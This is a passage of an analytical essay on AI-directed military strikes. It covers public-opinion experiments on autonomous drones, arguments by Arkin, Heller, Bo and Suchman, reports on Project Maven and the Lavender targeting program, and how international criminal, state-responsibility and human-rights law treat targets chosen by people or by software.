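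When the story gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were twice as high among those who read that both drones carried equal risk. Among those who read that the remotely controlled drone carried a modestly higher risk, the odds were ten times the odds at equal risk. These ratios and the 7% baseline imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone at equal risk and about 60% when it was somewhat safer. Making it much safer produced no further significant increase.

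Most people still preferred the pilot when accuracy was equal. Some may not have believed the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed on average that an autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and a piloted one 37%. But even those who thought the risks were about the same leaned towards the pilot.

A choice between two drones also shows which one people prefer, but not how strongly. If everything else is equal, even slight unease about software is enough to decide the choice. The shift to the autonomous drone when it was only modestly safer suggests that about half of the participants had real but weak unease. This is close to Kahn's ranking, which puts protecting civilians above avoiding an insult to enemy soldiers. About 40% still preferred the piloted drone, despite the higher risk to civilians.

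Telling participants that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not raise support for the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, most respondents agreed that it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot. Many people evidently share the philosophers' objection without describing it in terms of dignity. In the main experiment, people who scored higher on an index of concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. However, one item in the index was "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which nearly restates the preference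 it is supposed to explain.

### People who are under attack

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports similar results from an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error changed opinion similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

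*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent academic survey, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Describing it as a defence system probably raised its ratings, and a drone sent out to hunt for targets might have scored lower.

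The countries included Taiwan and Finland, which have threatening neighbours, but not Ukraine or any other active conflict zone, as Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. Feeling threatened may lead people to think about what such weapons could do for their own side.

Polling in Israel gives rare evidence of opinion in a country that has often been under rocket attack. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* reports a 2018 poll of 18,795 people, in which 61% opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them. Israelis split 41% to 41%, but only 500 were polled, and Ipsos puts the margin of error for a sample that size at about five percentage points either way. Ipsos also notes, in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous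 weapons systems* (2024), that its Israeli respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Israel builds such weapons too, so the even split might reflect pride or trust in its own army as much as experience of attack. Indians were more supportive than Israelis, with 50% in favour and 37% opposed.

These surveys and experiments mostly treat respondents as citizens deciding what an army should do. A Ukrainian might want her own army to have autonomous drones and still dread being targeted by a Russian one. A researcher could test for this difference by asking half the respondents to imagine being the commander in the Boko Haram scenario and the other half to imagine being a villager living beside the camp.

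### Separating what people know from what happened

In all the experiments on strikes, the researchers told participants who or what had chosen the target. They had to do this to get opinions of that choice, but the results therefore show the effect of *knowing* that software chose the target, while the no-difference argument is about people who don't know.

A better experiment would separately vary how volunteers are chosen for harm and what they are told about the choice. Volunteers would agree to a mild harm, such as a small shock. For some, a person would study each volunteer's profile and decide whom to shock. For others, the person would write a rule in advance and a program would apply it, which is much closer to an AI-directed strike than a computer acting alone. Some volunteers in each group would be told the truth about who or what had chosen them, some would be told the opposite,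 and some would be told nothing. Another group could believe that chance had decided, as some participants did in *Social redistribution of pain and money*. The researchers would compare only volunteers whom both the person and the rule had picked, because otherwise the two methods might have shocked different people.

Comparing participants who were told the truth with those told the opposite would show how much of any difference came from belief. Those told nothing should report the same pain whether a person or the program had chosen them, because everything they could detect would be the same. No experiment could find that an undetectable fact changed how a shock felt, so if their reports did differ, the most likely explanation would be that they had picked up a clue, such as a pause while the person decided.

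The experiment could still find out whether people care if a person or software selects them. Before the shocks, the researchers could ask volunteers how much of their payment they would give up to have a person look at their profile and decide, even if they would never learn whether this had happened. Those who paid would be showing that they had a stake in the choice itself, as the man with false friends has a stake in real friendship. Most people might pay nothing, which would make it harder to argue that selection by software is a loss like those in Nagel's examples.

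Whether a wrong matters if the victim doesn't feel it would still be a moral question. The volunteers would also know that the shock was small and that they could leave, so what they would give up to have a human decide might be a poor guide to what a soldier would give up.

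## Those who reject the line between human and machine targeting

Most participants in the experiments wanted a person to choose the target when accuracy was equal. Some writers on autonomous weapons think this preference is a mistake, and they often give several reasons in the same article. One is that only the results of a strike matter, so a machine that kills fewer civilians is better. Another is that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. A more radical reason is that people and software now share the work of targeting so thoroughly that human and machine targeting can no longer be separated. These claims support different rules, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

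### If only results count

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for judging by results in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not feel anger or panic. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target, while a frightened soldier might shoot sooner.

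In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) describes part of Arkin's design for a robot that would store the laws of war in its long-term memory as limits on every mission. Changing them would require two-key permission. Such a robot would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whoever gave the order.

An army that planned a massacre would be unlikely to buy such robots, and its commanders would probably hold both keys. The design also could not prevent mistakes. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will kill him without breaking any of its programmed rules. Arkin's case therefore depends mainly on how well machines recognise people. He has backed a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the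 required standard, but not a permanent ban.

Opponents concede much of this. Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, accepts that the case for autonomous weapons would be strong if they killed fewer non-combatants than human troops. But advocates tend to think about the accuracy of each attack, and an army that can find targets faster may also attack more often. If software halved the civilian deaths in each strike and tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

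In a related concession, Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make wars more common, because voters tolerate a war more easily when few of their own soldiers and few foreign civilians die. He adds that every improvement in precision over the past century has had the same effect.

### Somalia after Project Maven

Evidence from real campaigns is scarce. In December 2017 the American military introduced Project Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. Maven is the Pentagon programme whose software detected the vehicle near Barisha. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures:

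| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of about 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

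The figures cannot show that Maven caused any of this, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules on strikes there (The Intercept, 2019). Officers lower in the chain of command could then approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. It is unclear how much difference the looser rules made in practice. Truthout reports that in April 2017 the general in charge of American operations in Africa said he would still require near-certainty that a strike would harm no civilians.

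The designation came about nine months before Maven, so the earlier two-year period includes strikes under both sets of rules. A fairer test would compare strikes after Maven's arrival only with those made between the designation and its arrival, although that would leave even fewer strikes to analyse.

The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while the American military acknowledged two. Common Dreams later gave Airwars' range as 92 to 167. The minimum in the new analysis is 104 for just four years, so Airwars has apparently found more deaths or changed how it counts them.

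Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to advocates who say it did, but it does not show that Maven had no benefit. Early versions of the software detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Shabibi cites. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

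Maven is also very different from the robot Arkin had in mind. It found people and vehicles for human analysts and commanders, who decided what to attack. The Somalia figures are therefore weak evidence about AI-directed strikes. They are more relevant to the worry about the number of attacks, because Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster.

People who judge strikes only by their results, and see no moral importance in whether a human or a machine chose the target, still have a good reason to want governments to record which one did. Researchers can't learn whether people or software get better results without knowing this for each strike, or at least knowing which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses it. Casualty figures are becoming scarcer too. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that US Africa Command stopped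 sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

### The soldier in the comparison

Heller mainly argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, sets aside fear and anger, and acts on his decisions. Heller draws on decades of psychology to argue that no real soldier fights this way.

Some of his evidence is about perception. American military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing more often mistook tools for guns. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely to think that a man in a picture had one too. Strain also impairs judgment. When researchers made police officers anxious, the officers shot almost one in five surrendering suspects. In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively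 identify as combatants.

Heller finds the same failings in real attacks. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military was expecting a suicide bomber in a car of the same make and model as the one it struck, and the drone's operators disregarded signs that they were watching someone else. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of people. The forces had taken the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region.

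Heller also doubts that compassion does much good, because it cannot prevent mistakes and may lead to more deaths later. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German wandering about in the spring sunshine and scared him away instead of shooting him. Walzer admires them, but their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to murder prisoners.

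Part of the no-difference argument also appears in Heller's article. Some opponents say that people would fear death by a machine more than death by a human. Heller replies that this cannot be true, because a person under long-range attack cannot know whether a human or a machine is directing it. That does not follow, since fear depends on what people believe. But he is right that some people might prefer the machine. He cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a person may cause extra anguish, since the killer could take pity on you and does not. People whom drone pilots chased through Kherson might well agree with MacIntosh.

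Heller gives convincing evidence about people but weak evidence about machines. To show that software can recognise uniforms as well as people can, he cites a program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy. Sellers don't try to disguise their goods, but combat often involves opponents who work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave, as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) points out in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. Computer vision has improved greatly since both of them wrote, but Heller was still comparing real soldiers with a machine that did not yet exist. He admits that machines are not guaranteed to become better than soldiers at following the law, but he thinks it highly likely that they eventually will, partly because technology is far more likely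 to improve than human judgement.

Suchman doubts that better cameras would enable a machine to tell civilians from combatants. The law essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and she argues that nobody can turn this into instructions for a computer. Developers can now train software on examples instead of writing a definition, which partly answers her objection. But someone still has to label the examples, and a picture of a man digging beside a road may not show whether he is burying a mine or clearing a ditch. A soldier might not know either, but he could wait or ask.

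People write the software for autonomous weapons and launch them, so they can build their own biases into the weapons. Heller replies that they do this work in calmer conditions than a battle. He therefore wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before an attack, people would choose a lawful target or type of target and make sure the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Nobody would supervise the weapon after that. Heller thinks live supervision brings back the hurried judgement that the machine was supposed to replace. Supervisors tend to trust software too much, and they question it less as it proves more reliable. Reminding them that it can fail may make them ignore it when it is right.

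Calm conditions help people think, but someone who certifies a weapon in advance cannot see who will be in the target area when it arrives. A mistake made at that stage can also endanger more people than one made in the field. Software that mistakes shovels for rifles endangers everyone who encounters a drone running it, not only the people in front of one exhausted soldier. Testing could reveal the fault beforehand, but only if the tests included people with shovels.

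### Teams of people and software

The lawyer Marta Bo replied to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that setting humans against machines is misleading. Armed forces mostly want the two to work together, and Britain's defence AI strategy calls this its "default approach". People label the data that train the software and choose which patterns of behaviour it should treat as suspicious. The software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and an officer approves them.

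In a team like this, one mistake can lead to another. Suppose someone labels photographs of farm trucks as military vehicles. The software learns to flag farm trucks, and an officer with only a few seconds to decide approves an attack on one. The officer has made an error, but the earlier errors made it very likely. An investigator could blame the labeller, the software or the officer, and that choice would determine whether a table lists the strike under "human errors" or "machine errors".

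Bo also questions the claim that machines are more accurate. Nobody has reliable statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so there is no human baseline for comparison. An accurate system must also recognise both the people it should attack and those it should not. Software that marked every man in a city as a fighter would miss very few fighters, but it would also mark every civilian man. And a system that scores well on one set of test data may do worse in a new place, as Maven's early difficulties in unfamiliar terrain illustrate.

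Bo cites Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who expect "minotaur" teams, in which AI directs soldiers, to be more common than "centaur" teams, in which soldiers direct robots. They expect this because AI is arguably already better at the mental work of fighting than robots are at moving through rough or cluttered places.

Bo's argument fits Maven well, but not every weapon. If the manufacturer's account of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, nobody was working with them after launch. Researchers could also show the same recorded scenes to officers alone, officers using software, and software alone, then count the fighters each group missed and the civilians it marked as targets. Bo gives a good reason to include officers using software, but no reason to think the test would be pointless.

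Bo and Heller agree that officers tend to defer to software. Heller concludes that the officers' supervision adds little and that armies should rely on certification instead, while Bo concludes that responsibility should extend to everyone who shapes the system, including its developers.

### Lavender and approval in name only

The Israeli program Lavender is the hardest case for anyone who wants to separate human-directed strikes from AI-directed ones. +972 Magazine described it in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on what they had in common with known militants. Bo notes that regularly changing phone numbers could count against someone. The officers said the program had marked about 37,000 people at its peak, though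 the number depended on how broadly the army defined a militant.

The officers told +972 that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not really militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths. One officer described the human contribution as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male.

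The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both descriptions could be partly true, because officers under pressure may skip checks that the rules require. To settle the matter, outsiders would need the military's records of who approved what, when, and on what evidence.

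If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check could catch only one kind of mistake, marking a woman. A man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone would pass as a militant. The officer could refuse a target but had no information to help distinguish a militant from a man Lavender had wrongly marked.

The length of an officer's check matters less than whether the officer would probably have refused if the man had not been a militant. An officer who has followed a man for a week might approve an attack on him in two seconds and still have chosen him, while one who spends an hour looking only at a computer's score learns nothing beyond the score. For most of the wrongly marked men, it seems the officer would not have refused. An officer approved each strike, but software chose which man to kill, so it is more accurate to call these strikes AI-directed.

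Suchman explains that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is there to exclude arrangements like this one, because not every kind of human oversight of automated target identification is enough. She quotes a proposal that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, which requires far more than confirming that someone is male.

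People still made important choices in Gaza. According to +972, commanders decided how high a score made a man a target, chose to bomb men in their homes at night, and allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military says it assesses every strike individually. If the report is right, though, a child killed beside her father was not on any list, and people had set the limit that allowed her death.

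### Whether autonomy is a distraction

Some writers think that paying so much attention to autonomous weapons excuses the people who do the killing. Heller insists that when such a weapon kills someone, the person who chose what kinds of people and objects it would attack has decided to kill. Saying that an algorithm chose the target can obscure that person's role.

Drawing a line between human and machine targeting can suggest that killing was more acceptable when humans chose the targets. In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues that piloted drones had already turned war into something like hunting, in which one side pursues people who cannot fight back. If he is right, the most troubling change happened while humans were still choosing the targets.

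Heller makes a similar point about older weapons and tactics. Since the early 1960s, the Mark 46 torpedo has been able to attack any submarine it finds within range, and it has drawn little ethical objection. A ban on autonomous weapons would also not stop artillery barrages or signature strikes by piloted drones.

Responsibility for a strike can also disappear without AI. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved can feel blameless after civilians die. The person who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic number, while the commander may believe the estimate was sound. Both can blame flawed intelligence, and if software was involved, they can blame that too.

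None of this shows that campaigns against autonomous weapons make people more tolerant of other killing. Human Rights Watch belongs to the coalition that wants to restrict these weapons and also documented the piloted drone attacks in Kherson. Likewise, campaigning for a ban on landmines did not mean endorsing artillery.

The danger of distraction is greater when a rule treats any human approval as sufficient. An army could then comply by having an officer approve every name on a computer's list. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the description the UN experts adopted already leaves out systems such as Maven, because it requires one system both to select a target and to strike it.

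### Rules that follow from each view

Suppose an army wants to buy an autonomous drone that, in trials, mistakes civilians for fighters half as often as the army's pilots do. Someone who cares only about results would allow it, as long as somebody kept tracking deaths and withdrew the drone if they rose. They would also ban a piloted drone that did worse than the alternatives. Heller would want the army to certify the drone for particular kinds of target, but would not insist on a human supervisor. Bo's argument implies testing the drone with the people, data and time limits it would have in war, because testing it alone could miss mistakes that arise from how these interact.

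People who think there is no longer a line between human and machine targeting could draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Some might argue that autonomous weapons need no special treaty, because existing law already applies to every attack and nobody can say where autonomy begins. Others might argue that the rules for autonomous weapons should also cover programs like Lavender, where an officer approves targets, because that approval may change nothing.

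Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that soldiers have handed over so much of their thinking to machines that the lone human making a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction". He therefore wants a binding treaty that places duties on governments that use unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. His argument is strongest for networks of sensors and people. It is less convincing when he says these weapons are unpredictable because they adapt in real time, since a drone's recognition software often stays the same after training. Such a drone can still surprise its users, but more testing would make surprises less likely.

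Suchman also thinks autonomy arises from particular arrangements of people and technology, and does not belong to a human or a machine alone. She judges an arrangement by whether it allows people to remain responsible for what it does, so she would still separate weapons under meaningful human control from those that are not.

The better conclusion seems to be that human and machine targeting are different, even though some cases are hard to classify. A government still has to decide whether to treat those cases leniently or strictly.

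Armies could clarify some of the unclear cases by occasionally adding people they knew to be civilians to officers' lists, with safeguards to prevent an attack, and counting how many the officers approved. If officers approved nearly all of them, their signatures would be no reason to treat the system more leniently than an autonomous weapon.

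## What the law makes of who or what chose the target

The main treaties on the conduct of war do not expressly require a person to choose each target. The most detailed of them, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, imposes duties on people who plan and decide on attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether an army can fulfil those duties while leaving the final choice to software. Whether a person or software chose the target matters more in some branches of law than in others. A criminal court has to establish what a particular person intended, while a claim against a government can succeed without identifying any individual.

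### Rules for any attack

International humanitarian law has three main rules on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are practical steps towards obeying the other two rules, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon that endangers fewer civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be a school.

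These rules apply to every weapon. At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. On this view, the rules apply to the attack and the people behind it, whatever weapon they use. Launching an autonomous drone is a decision to attack, so a commander may do it only if she knows enough about the drone and the area to expect a lawful result. She does not also need to know which truck the drone will hit.

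People who think the law already requires a human choice usually rely on Article 57 of the protocol. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can have legal duties. Those planning or deciding must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are not civilian, and must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. If a drone will spend an hour looking for a truck, nobody can verify the target before launch, because nobody knows which truck it will be. Weighing the truck's military value against the lives of people nearby also seems to require judgement about a particular place and moment.

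Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one attack. The commander decided on the attack if it is the whole search of the valley, but if each strike on a truck is a separate attack, no person decided on any of them. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading. It also requires cancelling an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian, without specifying who must notice.

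Article 57 requires a person to decide on the attack, but its wording does not require a person to pick each object the weapon hits. It still limits how much a commander can leave undecided, because her checks become less reliable the longer a drone searches and the farther it travels. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while they are using it, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes. A tank is a military object by its nature and doesn't change in this way.

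Several countries, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, have not joined the protocol. Most governments regard its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds everyone, but countries outside the protocol can still dispute the details.

### The same four deaths in a criminal court

Suppose a drone destroys a van during a war and kills the four fruit pickers inside. The International Criminal Court can try people for intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They have knowledge of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

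In one version, a pilot watches the pickers load their crates, then fires at the van to frighten their village. She knows they are civilians and means to attack them, so she is guilty.

In another version, the pilot sees a type of van that enemy fighters also use. He thinks it may well be carrying civilians, but his shift is nearly over and he fires without looking again. He has broken the duty to verify his target and ignored a rule in Additional Protocol I that attackers must treat people as civilians if in doubt. But he did not intend to kill civilians and was not sure that he would. The International Criminal Court would probably acquit him, because its judges have interpreted "will occur" as close to certainty, which excludes ordinary recklessness.

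Another court might convict the pilot. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. His own country could also court-martial the pilot for neglecting his duty.

Now suppose that no pilot was involved. A commander sent an autonomous drone to search the road for army trucks, and its software mistook the van for one. Software has no intentions, so the court would have to examine hers:

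- If thorough tests had given her good reason to think that the drone could tell vans from trucks, she has committed no crime.
- If she knew that it often confused them and launched it anyway, she is in much the same position as the reckless pilot.
- If she knew that it would attack the first vehicle it found, and that only fruit pickers used the road at that hour, a court could find that she knew it would kill civilians. She would then be as guilty as the pilot who wanted to frighten the village.

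The verdict depends on what a person knew and wanted. If software chose the target, the relevant question is what that person knew and wanted at the time of the launch.

Article 30 is harder to apply when a commander launches many drones. Suppose each flight has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a civilian van by mistake. A commander who launches one drone can expect no civilians to die. If she launches fifty, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 99.5%. She is almost certain that civilians will die, though she doesn't know which flight will kill them. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty counts as knowledge. But a general who fights a long campaign with human pilots can be just as certain that some of them will make fatal mistakes, and courts do not treat that alone as an intention to attack civilians. The prosecutor would have to explain why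 a measured error rate in software is different, perhaps by arguing that the commander could have fixed the fault before launching the other forty-nine.

### The responsibility gap

A lawyer for the commander might also argue that she never attacked the van, because the drone did. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects this defence. Modern criminal law is about human acts, and in Gaeta's view the act of attacking always belongs to whoever uses the weapon, even if a malfunction makes it hit something the user did not intend.

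Her argument settles who acted, but not whether that person had the necessary state of mind. A user who could not have foreseen the malfunction did not intend its result. This is the usual example of a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible. Gaeta credits the philosopher Andreas Matthias with first drawing attention to it in 2004. Matthias thought societies would have to either accept that nobody is responsible for some of the mistakes of machines that learn or give up the benefits of those machines.

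Convicting anyone else instead is difficult. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually do their work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind. She also reports Bo's opposing view that programmers could be responsible if they were able to foresee the crime. Military commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do.

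Critics of the idea reply that much of the gap has little to do with machines. The reckless pilot would probably escape conviction at the International Criminal Court too, because of how its founders wrote Article 30. People chose the target when American forces attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The American military found that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody for war crimes, explaining that the term usually refers to intentional acts.

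The definition of a responsibility gap also covers fewer deaths than it seems to. If a commander launches a drone that she knows is unreliable, people can fairly blame her whether or not a court can convict her. The definition covers only deaths that nobody could have foreseen even with proper testing. Similar deaths occur when a well-made missile develops a fault and lands on a house.

Automation could still make it more common for nobody to be guilty. If a pilot fires despite doubts about a target, an investigator can question him about them or listen to what he told his crew. A commander who launched a drone an hour before the strike had no doubts about that target, because she never saw it. Article 30 also gives an army a perverse reason not to measure its drones' error rates, since commanders who don't know the rate are harder to convict.

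Governments could close much of the gap by making it a crime to attack recklessly, whatever the weapon. A court could then convict both the tired pilot and the commander who ignored bad test results, without having to decide whether an AI or a human directed the strike.

### When a state is responsible

A state breaks international law if conduct attributable to it violates one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers disobey orders. If an army's drone kills the fruit pickers, a member of that army either chose the van or launched a weapon that chose it. The state is responsible for that member's conduct either way, so to attribute the strike to the state, a claimant need only prove whose drone it was.

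A few scholars have argued that states could not be responsible for fully autonomous machines outside their direct and effective control. Gaeta considers attribution to the state "unquestionable", and warns that denying it would make a state's breach of the rules on attacks almost impossible to establish. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees for existing weapons, because a commander must always authorise their use. She suggests that if armies ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, the law could treat them as agents of the state, much like its soldiers and officials.

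The claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, and this may depend on who or what chose the target. Pacholska imagines an army base near a front line with an automated defence system. An armed group attacks a nearby village, and people flee through dark fields towards the base, carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them as a threat, and they keep coming despite lights and audio warnings. In one version, sentries confirm that the people approaching look hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. In the other, the system fires without waiting for anyone to confirm.

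In both versions the state's forces fire on civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Some think the rule is objective, so the state has broken it whatever anyone believed, and it doesn't matter whether the sentries or the system misjudged the villagers. Others think that "directing" an attack against civilians implies some intent, so a reasonable mistake doesn't violate the rule. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in past cases, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

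Governments often pay victims of mistaken attacks without admitting that they broke the law. Some scholars infer from this that reasonable mistakes are lawful, but Pacholska thinks the argument is weak because governments also make such payments after obvious violations.

If reasonable mistakes do excuse a state, a court needs a person whose belief it can assess. In the first version, it could examine what the sentries saw and whether the commander was right to trust them. When the system fired by itself, no person believed that these villagers were hostile. The court would instead have to consider whether it was reasonable to switch the system on near a village when it treated anyone who carried a blade and ignored a warning as an attacker. A claimant would then need test results and settings more than the sentries' testimony. Pacholska attributes this difficulty to an uncertainty about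 mistakes in war that predates AI.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has held a state responsible for damage without establishing who caused it. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters struck two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. In 1949 the court found Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area where direct evidence would have been. An army that holds the only records of a strike has a similar advantage over a claimant, although a court would have to extend the reasoning from control of territory to control of records.

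Only another state can bring a case like Britain's, and usually only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The fruit pickers' families would depend on their government to bring one.

### What relatives can find out

Human rights law gives individuals claims of their own. The right to life includes a duty on states to investigate when their agents may have killed someone unlawfully, and courts have looked beyond the person who fired. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. None of the three had a bomb with them. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but found that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled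 the operation.

The same reasoning would apply to a strike based on a list generated by software. An officer who approves a name may honestly believe that the person is a militant because the software rated him as one. An investigation that questioned only the officer would miss the source of the mistake, just as one that questioned only the soldiers in Gibraltar would have. A serious investigation therefore has to establish what the software contributed, even if the law would have judged the killing the same way had no software been involved.

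A later European case concerned a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, which a German colonel ordered on two fuel tankers that insurgents had stolen. The bombs killed many civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had been convinced that only insurgents were near the tankers. Hanan complained about the investigation, but in 2021 the European court found it adequate. The prosecutors could question the colonel about what he had believed and why. If software had selected the tankers, they would have needed its logs and settings, and somebody able to interpret them.

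The law is less settled on whether relatives may see such records. Additional Protocol I recognises "the right of families to know the fate of their relatives", but this mainly concerns people who are missing or dead, not how an attacker selected a target. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, went further in its 2018 guidance on the right to life. It wrote that states should in general disclose how they identify military targets and the legal basis for specific attacks. A government that followed this advice would have to reveal whether it used a program like Lavender or Maven. However, the guidance is not binding, and a description of the general process would not necessarily tell relatives whether software had marked their family member.

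The covenant also gives victims a right to an effective remedy, but many have no court that will hear their case. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer, lost two relatives in an American drone strike in 2012 and asked American judges to declare it unlawful. An appeals court dismissed his case in 2017, holding that decisions about such strikes were political questions for the other branches of government. The United States also maintains that the covenant does not apply outside its own territory. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 cannot sue it at the European court. These obstacles are the same whether a person or software chose the target.

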